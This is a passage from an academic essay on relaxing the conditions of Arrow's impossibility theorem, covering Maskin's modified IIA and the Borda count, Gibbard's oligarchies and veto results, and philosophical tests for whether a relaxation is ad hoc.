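Maskin's other two elections show what else IIA excludes. The points are Borda scores per 100 voters:

| | Election 3 | Election 4 |
|---|---|---|
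| 45% of voters | x, z, y | x, y, z |
| 55% of voters | y, x, z | y, x, z |
| Points for x | 245 | 245 |
| Points for y | 210 | 255 |
| Points for z | 145 | 100 |

The only difference between elections 3 and 4 is that the smaller group swaps y and z. In election 3, x leads y by 245 to 210, but in election 4 it trails by 245 to 255. This violates IIA because no voter changes their ranking of x and y.

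Maskin doesn't think this violation is a fault. Nobody ranks z first in either election, so z takes no first places from y. When the smaller group ranks z between x and y, that also suggests its members strongly prefer x to y, and IIA prevents the rule from using that information.

### Counting the alternatives in between

Maskin's *modified IIA* lets the group's ranking of x and y also depend on how many alternatives each person places between them. If each person ranks x and y the same way in two profiles, with the same number of alternatives between them, the group must rank x and y the same way in both. Peitler and Schlag trace the idea of counting the alternatives in between to a 1998 paper by Donald Saari. Maskin's earlier version required the same alternatives to lie between x and y, not just the same number.

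Plurality voting violates the modified condition. The 25% group never places Rubio between Kasich and Trump, so the overall ranking of those two must be the same in elections 1 and 2. The Borda count meets the condition, because the difference between the points a voter gives x and y depends only on which he prefers and how many alternatives he puts between them. Kasich leads Trump by 20 points in both elections, 235 to 215 in the first and 260 to 240 in the second.

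Maskin calls his condition necessary and sufficient for taking strength of preference into account. He imagines an observer who sees only rankings and has no reason, before the rule comes into use, to expect any alternative to be better liked than another. Suppose everyone's utility is 10 for their first choice, 6 for their second and 0 for their third. For someone who prefers x to y, the utility gap between the two is 10 if z ranks between them, 4 if z ranks below both, and 6 if z ranks above both.

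The gap is largest when z is in the middle, whatever the three numbers are. Whether the gap is larger with z above or below depends on the utility of the second choice, which the observer doesn't know. So the number of alternatives in between is the only evidence about strength of preference that the observer can get from a ranking. A rule that uses this evidence has to relax IIA at least as far as Maskin does, and relaxing IIA further would provide no more of it.

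This seems a good model for relaxing an axiom, because Maskin identifies the information that the original condition wrongly excludes and admits only that. But the argument depends on the alternatives being interchangeable from the observer's point of view, which is doubtful if people who know the rule decide which candidates run.

### Why the condition leads to the Borda count

Maskin proves that, for a continuous range of voters, the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies unrestricted domain, modified IIA and five other conditions. *Anonymity* means that the rule treats all voters alike, and *neutrality* means that it treats all alternatives alike. *Positive responsiveness* means that if x rises relative to y in someone's ranking, x doesn't fall relative to y in the group's, and any tie between them breaks in favour of x. *Ranking consistency* means that if separate sets of voters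 produce the same group ranking without ties, the top alternative in that ranking also comes first when the sets vote together. *Continuity* means that x and y tie at the boundary between the profiles where x wins and those where y wins.

The theorem needs every one of these conditions, because dropping any of them allows a different rule:

| Condition dropped | A rule that meets the others |
|---|---|
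| Unrestricted domain | Majority voting |
| Modified IIA | Instant runoff voting |
| Anonymity | A Borda count in which some voters have more weight |
| Neutrality | A Borda count with bonus points for some alternative |
| Positive responsiveness | Declaring every alternative tied |
| Ranking consistency | A rule devised by Gabriel Gendler |
| Continuity | A rule that departs from the Borda count only at one tied profile and its relabellings |

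A central step in the proof uses Condorcet's cycle. Suppose the voters are split equally among the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy. If the group ranked x above y, neutrality and anonymity would also require it to rank y above z and z above x, because the profile looks the same after we rename x as y, y as z and z as x. A ranking can't contain a cycle, so all three alternatives must tie.

In this profile, two thirds of the voters rank x one place above y, and one third rank y two places above x. Since x and y tie, each voter who ranks y two places above x offsets two who rank x one place above y, as in the Borda count.

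The reverse cycle shows how modified IIA escapes Arrow's theorem. If a third of the voters hold each of the rankings xzy, zyx and yxz, the alternatives must again tie, but now only a third of voters prefer x to y. Under IIA, x would have to tie with y whether one third or two thirds of voters preferred x, and positive responsiveness forbids that. Modified IIA avoids this conflict because the voters who prefer x to y in the reverse cycle rank x two places above y.

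Maskin acknowledges that the Borda count compares one person's preferences with another's, although none of his conditions mentions such comparisons. The observer's evidence showed only that the utility gap is larger on average when z lies in the middle, not that it is twice as large. The factor of two comes from combining modified IIA with equal treatment of voters and alternatives, so it is not an estimate of how strong anyone's preferences are.

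### Rules that pass the test and are not the Borda count

Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, showed that ranking consistency is needed to single out the Borda count when there are three candidates. He constructed a rule that satisfies modified IIA, unrestricted domain, anonymity, neutrality, Weak Pareto and a form of positive responsiveness, but sometimes contradicts the Borda count.

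The rule divides the voters into two blocs, one with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB and the other with ACB, CBA and BAC. It calculates Borda scores separately for each bloc, weights them by 2 plus the bloc's share of the electorate, and adds the two sets of scores. Voters in the larger bloc therefore count for slightly more.

Gendler's example has 31 voters:

| Voters | Preference between A and B | Bloc |
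|---|---|---|
| 19 | A one place above B | First |
| 8 | B two places above A | First |
| 4 | B one place above A | Second |

In the first bloc A leads by 19 − 16 = 3 points, and in the second B leads by 4. The Borda count therefore puts B ahead by one point. Gendler's rule multiplies A's lead by 2 + 27/31 and B's by 2 + 4/31, which gives about 8.61 for A and 8.52 for B, so A wins.

The rule satisfies modified IIA because, with three candidates, the gap between A and B in a voter's ranking determines the voter's bloc. For example, anyone who puts A one place above B must be in the first bloc. But there is no reason to give a voter more weight because many others rank the candidates in the same cyclic direction. Modified IIA allows the group to use the gap between two candidates as a measure of strength of preference, but it doesn't ensure that the group uses it that way.

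This construction fails with a fourth candidate because the gap no longer determines the cyclic direction of a ranking. In *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda*, Gendler (2024) proved that with four or more candidates, only the Borda count satisfies unrestricted domain, modified IIA, anonymity, neutrality and Weak Pareto. This result is stronger than Maskin's because it doesn't assume ranking consistency or continuity, and it also covers finite electorates.

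Maskin left open whether his theorem holds for finite electorates. His proof depends on profiles at which two alternatives tie exactly, and a small electorate may have no such profile. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extended the theorem to finitely many voters by replacing continuity with a new condition, which requires that the group ranking not be too sensitive to a small change in voters' preferences.

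Given these results, the link between modified IIA and the Borda count is unlikely to be an artifact of Maskin's other assumptions. The odd rules exist only when there are three candidates, and mild conditions exclude them. But the results don't settle whether the Borda count achieves what IIA was meant to achieve.

### Spoilers and false ballots under the Borda count

Maskin writes that modified IIA is strong enough to rule out spoilers. This depends on how he defines a spoiler. He treats a candidate who doesn't run as one whom every voter ranks last, so a spoiler is a candidate who changes the winner when some voters move him from the bottom of their rankings to the top.

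By this convention, y wins election 4, where z doesn't run, and x wins election 3, where z does. Most people would call z a spoiler, but he doesn't meet Maskin's definition because the smaller group ranks him in the middle when he runs.

Holliday (2025), in *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method*, treats immunity to spoilers, which he and Eric Pacuit had introduced earlier, as a separate condition from IIA. Under this condition, if y would win without z in the race, and a majority prefers y to z, then y must still win when z runs and loses. The Borda count violates this condition in election 3, where 55% of voters prefer y to z but x wins.

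A party can exploit this weakness. Suppose 60% of voters prefer x to y, so x would win a two-way race. y's party then nominates a second candidate, y′, whom everyone considers slightly worse than y. The 60% now rank x, y, y′, and the other 40% rank y, y′, x. Per 100 voters, x gets 220 points and y gets 240, so y wins because the party added a candidate whom nobody ranks first.

The observer's reasoning fails here because the party chose y′ to fall between y and x on its supporters' ballots, so his position isn't evidence that they feel strongly. Modified IIA prevents vote-splitting but allows the opposite problem, in which a party gains by nominating similar candidates.

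The same two elections show how easily voters can misreport their preferences. Suppose election 4 gives the honest rankings. If x's supporters move z above y on their ballots, they produce election 3, and x wins. Each altered ballot takes one point from y, which leads by 10 points per 100 voters, so x wins if only slightly more than 10% of the electorate does this. The position of z was supposed to indicate how strongly these voters prefer x to y, but they can put z wherever they like.

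If y's supporters respond by ranking x last, y gets 210 points, z gets 200 and x gets 190. Every voter really considers z the worst candidate, but z comes second and nearly wins. Borda reportedly answered this kind of criticism by saying that his method was intended only for honest men.

Maskin replies that adding up reported utilities gives people a reason to exaggerate even when there are only two alternatives. The Borda count does not, because with two alternatives it is the same as majority voting. This is a fair defence of the Borda count against rules that use utilities, but not against other rules based on rankings.

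The Borda count can satisfy IIA if the domain is restricted enough. Maskin cites a result by Barbie, Puppe and Tasnádi that, with three alternatives, the Borda count is immune to misreporting on essentially one domain, which contains only the rankings in a Condorcet cycle. In that domain, everyone who prefers x to y ranks them one place apart, and everyone who prefers y to x ranks them two places apart. The order of two alternatives therefore determines the gap between them, so IIA and modified IIA are equivalent, and the Borda count satisfies both. *Arrow's single peaked domains, richness, and domains for plurality* (2024) extends the point to more alternatives, where the Borda count satisfies Arrow's IIA only on domains with a nested cyclic structure. The Borda count thus works on the rankings that make majority voting fail, but it is hard to think of a reason why a real electorate would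 hold only those rankings.

### Using preferences about other outcomes

Other weakenings of IIA suit choices about how to divide resources. Marc Fleurbaey and colleagues developed a condition, often called *weak independence*, for comparing the fairness of different divisions. It lets the group's comparison of two divisions depend on which other bundles of goods each person finds exactly as good as their own. Hansson had proposed a condition of this kind in his 1973 paper criticising Arrow.

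Suppose Ann and Bob share 10 apples and 10 loaves. Ann cares only about the total number of items, while Bob wants apples and loaves in equal numbers and has no use for extras. Division P gives Ann 8 apples and 2 loaves and leaves Bob 2 apples and 8 loaves. Division Q gives Ann 4 of each and Bob 6 of each. Ann prefers P because it gives her 10 items instead of 8, and Bob prefers Q.

One rule measures each person's bundle by the share of all the food that he would find just as good. Under P, Ann's bundle is as good to her as 5 of each food, or 50% of the total, and Bob's is as good to him as 2 of each, or 20%. Under Q, Ann's share is 40% and Bob's is 60%. If the rule gives priority to the person with the smaller share, it ranks Q above P.

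Now suppose that Bob, like Ann, cares only about the total. He still prefers Q, since it gives him twelve items instead of ten. But he now finds his bundle under P as good as half of everything. The smaller share is therefore 50% under P and 40% under Q, so the rule chooses P. This violates IIA, since neither person's ranking of P and Q has changed.

The violation is justified because Bob's original tastes made his bundle under P nearly worthless to him, which is relevant to whether P is fair. The rule takes this into account using his ordinary preferences about food, without comparing his happiness with Ann's. In 2005 Fleurbaey, Kotaro Suzumura and Koichi Tadenuma also showed that the impossibility remains under a smaller weakening of independence, which lets the rule use only the rates at which people would exchange small amounts of one good for another.

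Peitler and Schlag propose using preferences about unavailable outcomes. They start from an example by Pearce about five kindergarten children. Under option x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under option y, those four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth recovers. Four of the five prefer x, and a rule that satisfies IIA can't take into account how much more the fifth child has at stake.

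Peitler and Schlag add four outcomes that are possible but not available. In each, one of the first four children dies and everyone else gets 1,001 toys. They then set each child's utility at 0 for his worst possible outcome and 1 for his best. Option x scores about 4, because four children have their best outcome and one has his worst. Option y scores almost 5, because every child is close to his best outcome, so y wins.

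They prove that weakening either IIA or menu independence leads to a rule that adds up utilities scaled from 0 to 1. The scale runs from the worst to the best of all possible outcomes if they weaken IIA, and from the worst to the best of the available outcomes if they weaken menu independence. When only x and y are available, the second rule gives x a score of 4 and y a score of 1. It therefore lets the fifth child die, so only weakening IIA handles the example that motivates the proposal.

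That version has its own problem, because someone has to decide which outcomes count as possible. If we leave out the four extra outcomes, x wins again. Peitler and Schlag criticise a related theory for letting a planner justify almost any decision by choosing what is relevant, but their own rule gives a planner some of the same freedom. They also measure utility by people's choices between gambles. Maskin objects that a person's attitude to risk is different from the strength of their preferences, and that it has doubtful moral relevance when the options involve no risk.

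### Forbidding only reversals

Nicholas Baigent proposed a much smaller relaxation in 1987. Under his *weak IIA*, if each voter ranks x and y the same way in two profiles, the group may not rank x strictly above y in one and strictly below y in the other. It may still rank x above y in one and tie them in the other. The Borda count violates even this condition, since it reverses x and y between elections 3 and 4.

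Weak IIA doesn't help enough, though it sounds reasonable. With four or more alternatives, any rule that satisfies it along with unrestricted domain, social ordering and Weak Pareto gives one person a veto over every comparison. If that person strictly prefers x to y, the group can never rank y strictly above x, though unlike a dictator, he can't force the group to rank x strictly above y.

In *Escaping Arrow's Theorem*, Holliday and Kelley (2021) trace the difficulty to combining IIA with the demand for a full ordering. Keeping IIA but requiring only that the group's strict preferences contain no cycles also leads to vetoes. They show that weakening both conditions together avoids the impossibility.

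Their proposal keeps part of IIA by making the *advantage* of x over y depend only on how voters rank those two. The advantage could be the margin of victory in a head-to-head vote. The group ranks x above y if this advantage exceeds a *standard*, which may depend on the rest of the profile but can't be negative. At most one of the two alternatives can therefore have an advantage that exceeds the standard, so the reversals that weak IIA forbids can't occur.

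Holliday and Kelley justify the variable standard with two profiles of three voters. The rankings are ABC, BAC and ABC in the first, and ABC, BCA and CAB in the second. In both, voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, and voter 2 prefers B to A. This two-to-one majority seems enough to rank A above B in the first profile. It isn't enough in the second, which is Condorcet's cycle, because a rule that treats all voters equally and all alternatives equally can't rank any alternative strictly above another there without creating a cycle.

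*Split Cycle*, a method developed by Holliday and Pacuit, fits this model. It ranks x above y if x beats y by more than the smallest margin in each chain of majority victories leading from y back to x. Suppose four voters rank the candidates ABC, two rank them BCA and three rank them CAB. A beats B by 5 votes, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 1. Split Cycle ranks A above B and B above C, because both margins exceed 1, the smallest margin in each chain back. It doesn't rank C above A, because C's margin of 1 is less than 3, the smallest margin in the chain from A through B to C.

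The group therefore ranks A above B and B above C, and A wins because nothing ranks above it. But the method doesn't rank A against C, so the result isn't the ordering that Arrow required. In return, Split Cycle satisfies Holliday and Pacuit's immunity to spoilers. It ranks y above x in both elections 3 and 4, so y still wins when z enters. But it doesn't use the evidence about strength of preference that led Maskin to relax IIA.

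## Weakening the group ranking and the return of concentrated power

Split Cycle relaxes both IIA and the social ordering condition. Other theorists kept IIA and relaxed only the ordering condition. Buchanan had given them a reason to do so in *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets* (1954), where he objected that a group is not a person and need not have a ranking of its own. Econlib's *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter he later wrote with Gordon Tullock, begins with the same concern and argues that anyone who speaks of rational choice must first specify who is supposed to be rational.

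Arrow replied that transitivity keeps the final choice independent of the path that leads to it. This is a good reason for some condition on the group ranking, but it supports a weaker condition than the one he imposed.

### How much transitivity path independence needs

Plott (1973) made Arrow's idea precise in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*. Suppose a group divides the alternatives into smaller sets, chooses from each set, and then chooses again among those it kept. At each stage it keeps every alternative that no other in the set beats, so it may keep several. The procedure is *path independent* if the final choice is the same for every initial division.

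Arrow required both strict preferences and ties to be transitive. A preference is *quasi-transitive* if its strict part is transitive, even if its ties are not. For example, someone may notice no difference between rooms at 20 and 21 °C, or between 21 and 22 °C, and still prefer 20 to 22.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Plott's analysis shows that quasi-transitivity is enough for path independence. An alternative that nothing beats survives every round. If something beats an alternative, we can look for what beats the winner, and so on until we reach an alternative that nothing beats. This search must end because there are finitely many alternatives and strict preferences are transitive. Transitivity also means that the unbeaten alternative beats the one we started from. The unbeaten alternative reaches the last round and eliminates the starting one there, if nothing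 has done so earlier. The group therefore always ends up with the alternatives that are unbeaten in the full set.

Even if the group ranking has no cycles, the outcome can depend on the order in which the group considers the alternatives. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and A ties with C. If the group first chooses from {A, B}, B is eliminated, and A and C tie in the final round. If it first chooses from {A, C}, both survive to face B in the final round, and only A is unbeaten.

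Quasi-transitivity thus looks like a principled relaxation, because it serves the purpose Arrow gave for his condition and drops only what that purpose doesn't need. In 1969 Amartya Sen showed that it is also compatible with all of Arrow's other conditions.

### Gibbard's oligarchies

Sen's example was the *Pareto extension rule*. If nobody is indifferent, this rule ranks one alternative above another when everyone prefers it, and otherwise ranks them as tied. In Condorcet's cycle, with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, voter 2 objects to ranking A above B, voter 3 to ranking B above C, and voter 1 to ranking C above A, so all three alternatives tie. That removes the cycle, but the group is no closer to a decision. Two alternatives would also tie if 999 people preferred one and a single person preferred the other.

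Sen noted that few people would find this rule attractive. Allan Gibbard, then a graduate student in philosophy, discovered that the alternatives were no better. In an interview (Adler and Weymark 2021, *Allan Gibbard*), he recalled attending a Harvard seminar in which Sen spent a session advocating quasi-transitivity. Gibbard answered Sen in his term paper.

His theorem concerns rules that satisfy unrestricted domain, Weak Pareto and IIA, for three or more alternatives and a finite population. If the group preference is complete and quasi-transitive, there is exactly one set of people, the *oligarchy*, with two powers:

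- If all the oligarchs prefer x to y, the group ranks x above y.
- If even one oligarch prefers x to y, the group does not rank y above x.

Two oligarchs who disagree therefore produce a tie, whatever everyone else wants. A dictatorship is an oligarchy with one member. Gibbard called these arrangements liberum veto oligarchies, after the rule that let any single deputy block the decisions of the old Polish–Lithuanian parliament. *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions* (Gibbard 2014), the published version of the term paper, describes such an oligarchy as a "vastly unsatisfactory system".

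Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, gives a short proof. The whole population is decisive by Weak Pareto, so there must be a smallest decisive group, G. Suppose one of its members, Carla, prefers x to y and the rest of G prefer y to x. Add a third alternative, w:

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Carla | x w y |
| The rest of G | y x w |
| Everyone else | w above y, with x anywhere |

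All of G prefers x to w, so the group ranks x above w. If the group also ranked y above x, it would have to rank y above w, since strict preference is transitive. But only the rest of G prefers y to w, so they would be decisive without Carla. This contradicts the assumption that G is the smallest decisive group. So the group can't rank y above x, and by IIA this holds in every profile where people have these preferences between x and y. The argument also works if some members of G share Carla's preference or are indifferent.

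Arrow's proof uses full transitivity to show that any decisive group of more than one person contains a smaller decisive group, so one person must be decisive alone. If the group ranking is only quasi-transitive, the smallest decisive group can have several members, who can block each other.

Condorcet's cycle shows how the result depends on who the oligarchs are:

| Oligarchs | Group preference | Unbeaten alternatives |
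|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A above B above C | A |
| Voters 1 and 2 | B above C, with A tied with both | A and B |
| All three voters | All tied | A, B and C |

A rule that treats voters alike must make everyone an oligarch. Sen showed that, with a slightly stronger Pareto condition, the only such rule is the Pareto extension rule. The group can therefore spread power widely only by deciding less. If each oligarch ranked two alternatives at random, two oligarchs would agree half the time, five about 6% of the time, and ten about 0.2%.

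Gibbard later rewrote his theorem as a reply to the philosopher Frederic Schick, who had called the transitivity of social preferences untenable. He did not submit the paper, because economists including Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein had since proved the same result. The published version, Gibbard (2014), *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, calls the new dilemma "as embarrassing as Arrow's".

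### Ruling out only cycles

A group that only needs an unbeaten alternative can relax the condition further and require only that its strict preferences never form a cycle. This gives up path independence but allows rules that give nobody a veto.

Suppose 100 people vote on three alternatives, and the group ranks x above y only if at least 67 of them prefer x to y. A cycle would need three such majorities. Each would exclude at most 33 people, for a total of at most 99, so at least one person would belong to all three and have cyclic preferences, which is impossible. The rule treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike, and it satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except social ordering.

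The agenda can still matter. If 34 voters rank the alternatives ABC, 33 rank them BCA and 33 rank them CAB, A beats B and B beats C, each by 67 to 33. Only 66 voters prefer C to A, one short of the number needed, so those two tie. A therefore wins outright under one agenda and ties with C under another.

The required majority also grows with the number of alternatives. It is more than three quarters of the votes for four alternatives and more than nine tenths for ten. Once there are as many alternatives as voters, a decision requires unanimity, so every voter has a veto.

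In 1977 Julian Blau and Rajat Deb proved a similar limit for rules that satisfy unrestricted domain and IIA, treat alternatives alike, and never penalise an alternative for gaining support. Under such a rule, if there are at least as many alternatives as voters and the group preference never cycles, some voter has a veto over every comparison.

Condorcet's cycle provides the proof for three voters. If nobody has a veto, any two voters can overrule the third on any pair. Only voter 2 objects to ranking A above B, only voter 3 to ranking B above C, and only voter 1 to ranking C above A. The group therefore has to rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is a cycle. With more voters, each voter's ranking starts one place further along the same circle of alternatives than the previous voter's, so all but one voter agree at each step around the circle.

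Mas-Colell and Sonnenschein had derived a veto result in a different way in 1972, by requiring positive responsiveness, under which one voter's change of mind is enough to break a tie. The 67-vote rule violates this because votes of 50 to 50 and 51 to 49 both produce a tie. With positive responsiveness and Arrow's other conditions, some voter has a veto in all but the smallest groups, even with only three alternatives.

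How serious these results are depends on the choice being made. A large club with three candidates can use the 67-vote rule if it accepts frequent ties. A committee of five choosing among twenty budgets cannot use such a rule unless it favours some budgets over others or gives up another condition.

### Leaving some pairs unranked

We can also keep full transitivity and drop completeness, so that the group sometimes does not compare two alternatives. This too seems well motivated, because a transitive ranking of a finite set always leaves some alternative unbeaten, even if the ranking is incomplete, and the argument above for path independence still applies.

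Weymark proved that the oligarchy returns here too. His proof supposes only that the group ranks y at least as high as x. Full transitivity then puts y strictly above w, and the rest of G would again be decisive without Carla. So if an oligarch prefers x to y, the group can't rank y above x or level with it. When two oligarchs disagree about x and y, the group has to leave those options unranked against each other.

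Weymark also points out that when nobody is indifferent, the unbeaten alternatives are the same as under Gibbard's rules with the same oligarchs. If all three voters in Condorcet's cycle are oligarchs, A, B and C all remain unbeaten, whether the group calls them tied or unranked.

The difference between unranked and tied alternatives appears when one of them improves slightly. Suppose everyone ranks a new alternative, A+, immediately above A. The group ranks A+ above A, but voter 2 still prefers B to both, so A+ and B remain unranked. If A and B had been tied under a transitive ranking, the group would have ranked A+ above B. A lack of preference that persists despite small improvements is called a preferential gap, and some researchers propose building such gaps into artificial agents.

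If the group ranking must be both complete and fully transitive, no oligarchy of two or more people is possible, and only Arrow's dictator remains. A similar result holds for a single person who judges options by several qualities. *Individual Choice when Objects have "Ordinal" Properties* (1975) finds that if the qualities are merely ordinal, transitive choice has to give one of them lexicographic priority.

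Incompleteness alone does not lead to oligarchy. Sen's rough comparisons between people also produce incomplete rankings, but they use information about gains and losses that Weymark's theorem excludes. Split Cycle leaves some pairs unranked but avoids oligarchy because it also relaxes IIA.

Gibbard attributes Arrow's result chiefly to two requirements that all these relaxations keep. *Independence* means that preferences about unavailable options don't affect the choice. *Fixity* means that the group chooses according to a single group preference that stays the same whatever options are available. Buchanan's objection, if accepted, counts against fixity, because a group with no preferences of its own has no preference that could stay fixed. The group could instead recount Borda points for whichever candidates are available. But with only two candidates the Borda count is the same as majority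 voting, so in Condorcet's cycle the agenda would again determine the winner.

### Dropping Weak Pareto

Weak Pareto is harder to argue against than social ordering, though it has exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. Their agreement rests on beliefs that can't both be right, so it is poor evidence that the duel is a good idea. That is a reason to disregard some unanimous preferences about risky options, but not when everyone knows what each option involves.

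Even dropping Weak Pareto altogether achieves little. In 1972 Robert Wilson considered rules that satisfy unrestricted domain, social ordering and IIA, and replaced Weak Pareto with the minimal requirement that, for any x and y, the group ranks x at least as high as y in at least one profile. He proved that with three or more alternatives, every such rule declares all alternatives tied in every profile, or has a dictator, or has an *inverse dictator*, a person whose strict preferences the group always reverses.

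An inverse dictatorship satisfies non-dictatorship. Nobody's preferences always prevail, because anyone who agrees with the inverse dictator loses along with him. But his ballot still settles every comparison on which he isn't indifferent. If he learns how the rule works, he can reverse his ballot and make the group ranking match his strict preferences.

Without Wilson's minimal requirement, the group can also impose part of the ranking. For example, the rule that follows Ann on holidays and Bob on chores works on an unrestricted domain if the group may ignore a unanimous preference for a chore over a holiday. Ann and Bob each still dictate part of the ranking.

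### Infinite populations

Peter Fishburn proved that all five of Arrow's conditions can hold in an infinite population. But the splitting step of Arrow's proof still works there, so whenever a decisive group is split in two, one of the parts is decisive.

Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann showed in 1972 what this implies. If we represent the population as the points on a line, each segment contains a definite share of it. If we cut the line into 100 equal segments, exactly one is decisive, because two separate groups can't both prevail when they disagree. If we cut that segment into 100 equal parts, one of those is decisive too. After five rounds, one ten-billionth of the population decides every question on which its members agree, and we can keep cutting forever. They described this as an invisible dictator.

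Under such a rule, a finite decisive group would contain a dictator, so no finite group is decisive. If nobody is indifferent, the group ranking therefore stays the same when any finite number of people change their votes. The rule satisfies non-dictatorship, yet an arbitrarily small share of the population can overrule everyone else.

An infinite population also affects Gibbard's theorem, because there may be no smallest decisive group to serve as the oligarchy. Suppose the voters are an endless sequence of generations, and the rule ranks policy x above y if all but finitely many generations prefer x. The resulting strict preferences are transitive, and no generation has a veto. But the preferences of everyone who will live in the next million years have no effect on the ranking.

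### When a veto is acceptable

One possible response to the veto theorems is that vetoes aren't always bad. A marriage requires the consent of both people. Many criminal courts require a unanimous jury to convict. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can block a resolution on most matters.

The Security Council's permanent members are not an oligarchy in Gibbard's sense, because they need the votes of at least four of the ten other members to pass a resolution. If the Council compared proposals in pairs by this rule, the vetoes would prevent cycles, since no permanent member has cyclic preferences, but the group's strict preference might not be transitive. Suppose all five permanent members rank three proposals in the order xyz. Four of the other members rank them zxy, four rank them yzx and two rank them zyx. Then x beats y and y beats z, each with the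 support of the five permanent members and four others, but x doesn't beat z because none of the other ten members prefers x to z.

These institutions can justify their vetoes because each veto protects a default that the group has a reason to favour. If one person refuses a marriage, both stay single. If a juror blocks a conviction, the defendant isn't convicted, and the presumption of innocence is a reason to prefer failing to convict a guilty person to convicting an innocent one.

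Gibbard's oligarchs each have a veto over every comparison. When they disagree, the alternatives tie, and his theorem provides no default, so somebody still has to choose. In Condorcet's cycle, the Pareto extension rule leaves the choice among A, B and C to whoever breaks ties. Path independence was meant to take power away from the person who sets the agenda, but here it can give the same power to a chair who breaks ties. If the group keeps the status quo instead, one person who benefits from it can block a change that everyone else wants. The Polish liberum veto worked much like this, and many historians blame it for paralysing the state before the constitution of 1791 abolished it.

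So a defender of one of these rules has to explain why particular people should hold vetoes and what the group will do when they use them. Showing that nobody is a dictator doesn't explain either. Arrow excluded dictators because he wanted a collective method. We should check a relaxation against that aim, because the power he objected to can return in a form that his definition of a dictator doesn't cover.

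### How a relaxation changes another condition

Under Arrow's other conditions, non-dictatorship rules out every oligarchy, because an oligarchy of two or more people can't exist when the group ranking is complete and transitive. If the ranking only has to be quasi-transitive, any non-empty set of people can be the oligarchy. Ten people can form 1,023 such sets, and non-dictatorship rules out only the ten that contain one person.

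Anyone who relaxes the ordering condition should therefore restate non-dictatorship too. If the new version bans individual vetoes, Gibbard's theorem becomes another impossibility theorem, with a weaker ordering condition than Arrow's and a stronger ban on concentrated power. If it only requires the rule to treat all voters alike, the theorem implies that everyone has a veto. Anyone who drops Weak Pareto should also restate non-dictatorship, because a ban on dictators does not by itself exclude inverse dictators.

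A relaxation can also make non-dictatorship too strict, as it does for Zelig, the conformist who counts as a dictator only because he always agrees with one of his two colleagues. Aanund Hylland made a related point about analyses that consider only one profile, where a "dictator" may just happen to be on the winning side of every issue in a perfectly democratic vote.

Under Arrow's definition, a person is a dictator if the group's preferences always match his. This match is good evidence of power only if the domain includes profiles where he disagrees with everyone else. If a restricted domain leaves those profiles out, we can extend the rule to them and see whether he still prevails.

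## Tests that separate a principled relaxation from an ad hoc one

Theorists had a good reason to allow intransitive ties, but the resulting rules were oligarchies. Assuming an infinite population also removes the contradiction, but real groups are finite, so we have no good reason to assume it. Only the infinite population is ad hoc, although neither relaxation gives a group what it wants. We therefore need to ask what makes a relaxation ad hoc and, separately, whether it gives a group what it wants.

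### What philosophers of science mean by ad hoc

Scientists face a similar problem when an experiment contradicts a theory. They can change one assumption to save the rest, but some of these changes look more like excuses than progress.

Karl Popper thought that an ad hoc change makes a theory less testable. Suppose the theory is that all bread nourishes, and then several people in a French village die after eating bread. Changing the theory to "all bread nourishes except the bread in that village" saves it by withdrawing the prediction that failed.

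Popper's best-known example of an ad hoc hypothesis doesn't fit his account. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium physicists thought carried light. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz each suggested that objects contract in the direction of their motion, just enough to hide the effect. Lorentz admitted that inventing hypotheses this way was somewhat artificial. But as Adolf Grünbaum pointed out in 1959, the contraction hypothesis did make a new prediction, which a later experiment refuted.

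Many philosophers instead call a hypothesis ad hoc if it has no evidence apart from the result it was meant to explain. Schindler, in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, objects that this would count the prediction of Neptune as ad hoc. Astronomers proposed the planet to explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus and had no other evidence for it, but there is no sign that anyone thought the proposal ad hoc. Newton's theory gave them good reason to believe that an unseen planet was causing the irregularities.

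Schindler concludes that a change is ad hoc if neither the theory it saves nor accepted background theories give a good reason to believe it. For example, to explain why Mercury and Venus never appear far from the sun, Ptolemy's followers had to stipulate that the centres of the small circles on which these planets moved always stayed in line with the Earth and the sun. Nothing else in their astronomy gave a reason for this. In Copernicus's system, the two planets orbit inside the Earth's orbit, so they can't appear far from the sun.

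In *Proofs and Refutations*, Imre Lakatos studied how mathematicians respond to counterexamples, using Leonhard Euler's claim that the vertices of a polyhedron minus its edges plus its faces always equal 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cubic hole inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. One response is to redefine "polyhedron" so that the hollow cube isn't one, which Lakatos called *monster-barring*. A better response is to find the step of the proof that fails for the hollow cube. The proof removes one face and stretches the remaining surface flat, which is impossible when the surface has two separate parts. Lakatos recommended making the hidden assumption, that the surface can be flattened this way, a condition of the theorem.

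Julian Blau did much the same for Arrow's theorem. Ann and Bob's holidays and chores are a counterexample to Arrow's original version. Blau repaired it by adding the condition the proof needed, namely that every triple be free, rather than by declaring that people who always prefer holidays to chores don't have genuine preferences.

Schindler's definition covers only changes that rescue a theory from contrary data, and no experiment contradicts Arrow's conditions. Smid's definition, in *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions* (2022), also covers paradoxes. Under this definition, a solution is ad hoc if it doesn't diagnose how the problem arose, or if no good explanation supports it, provided that it is reasonable to demand both. Excluding the village's bread comes with neither a diagnosis nor an explanation. We have both if we learn that the bread contained ergot and that ergot is a poison.

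A solution can be general and still be ad hoc. Mathematicians assumed that every description defines a set until Bertrand Russell asked whether the set of all sets that don't contain themselves contains itself. Either answer leads to a contradiction. The rule that every description defines a set except when this leads to a contradiction is general, but it doesn't explain why some descriptions fail. Similarly, a domain that excludes only the profiles that make majority voting cycle doesn't explain why those profiles produce cycles.

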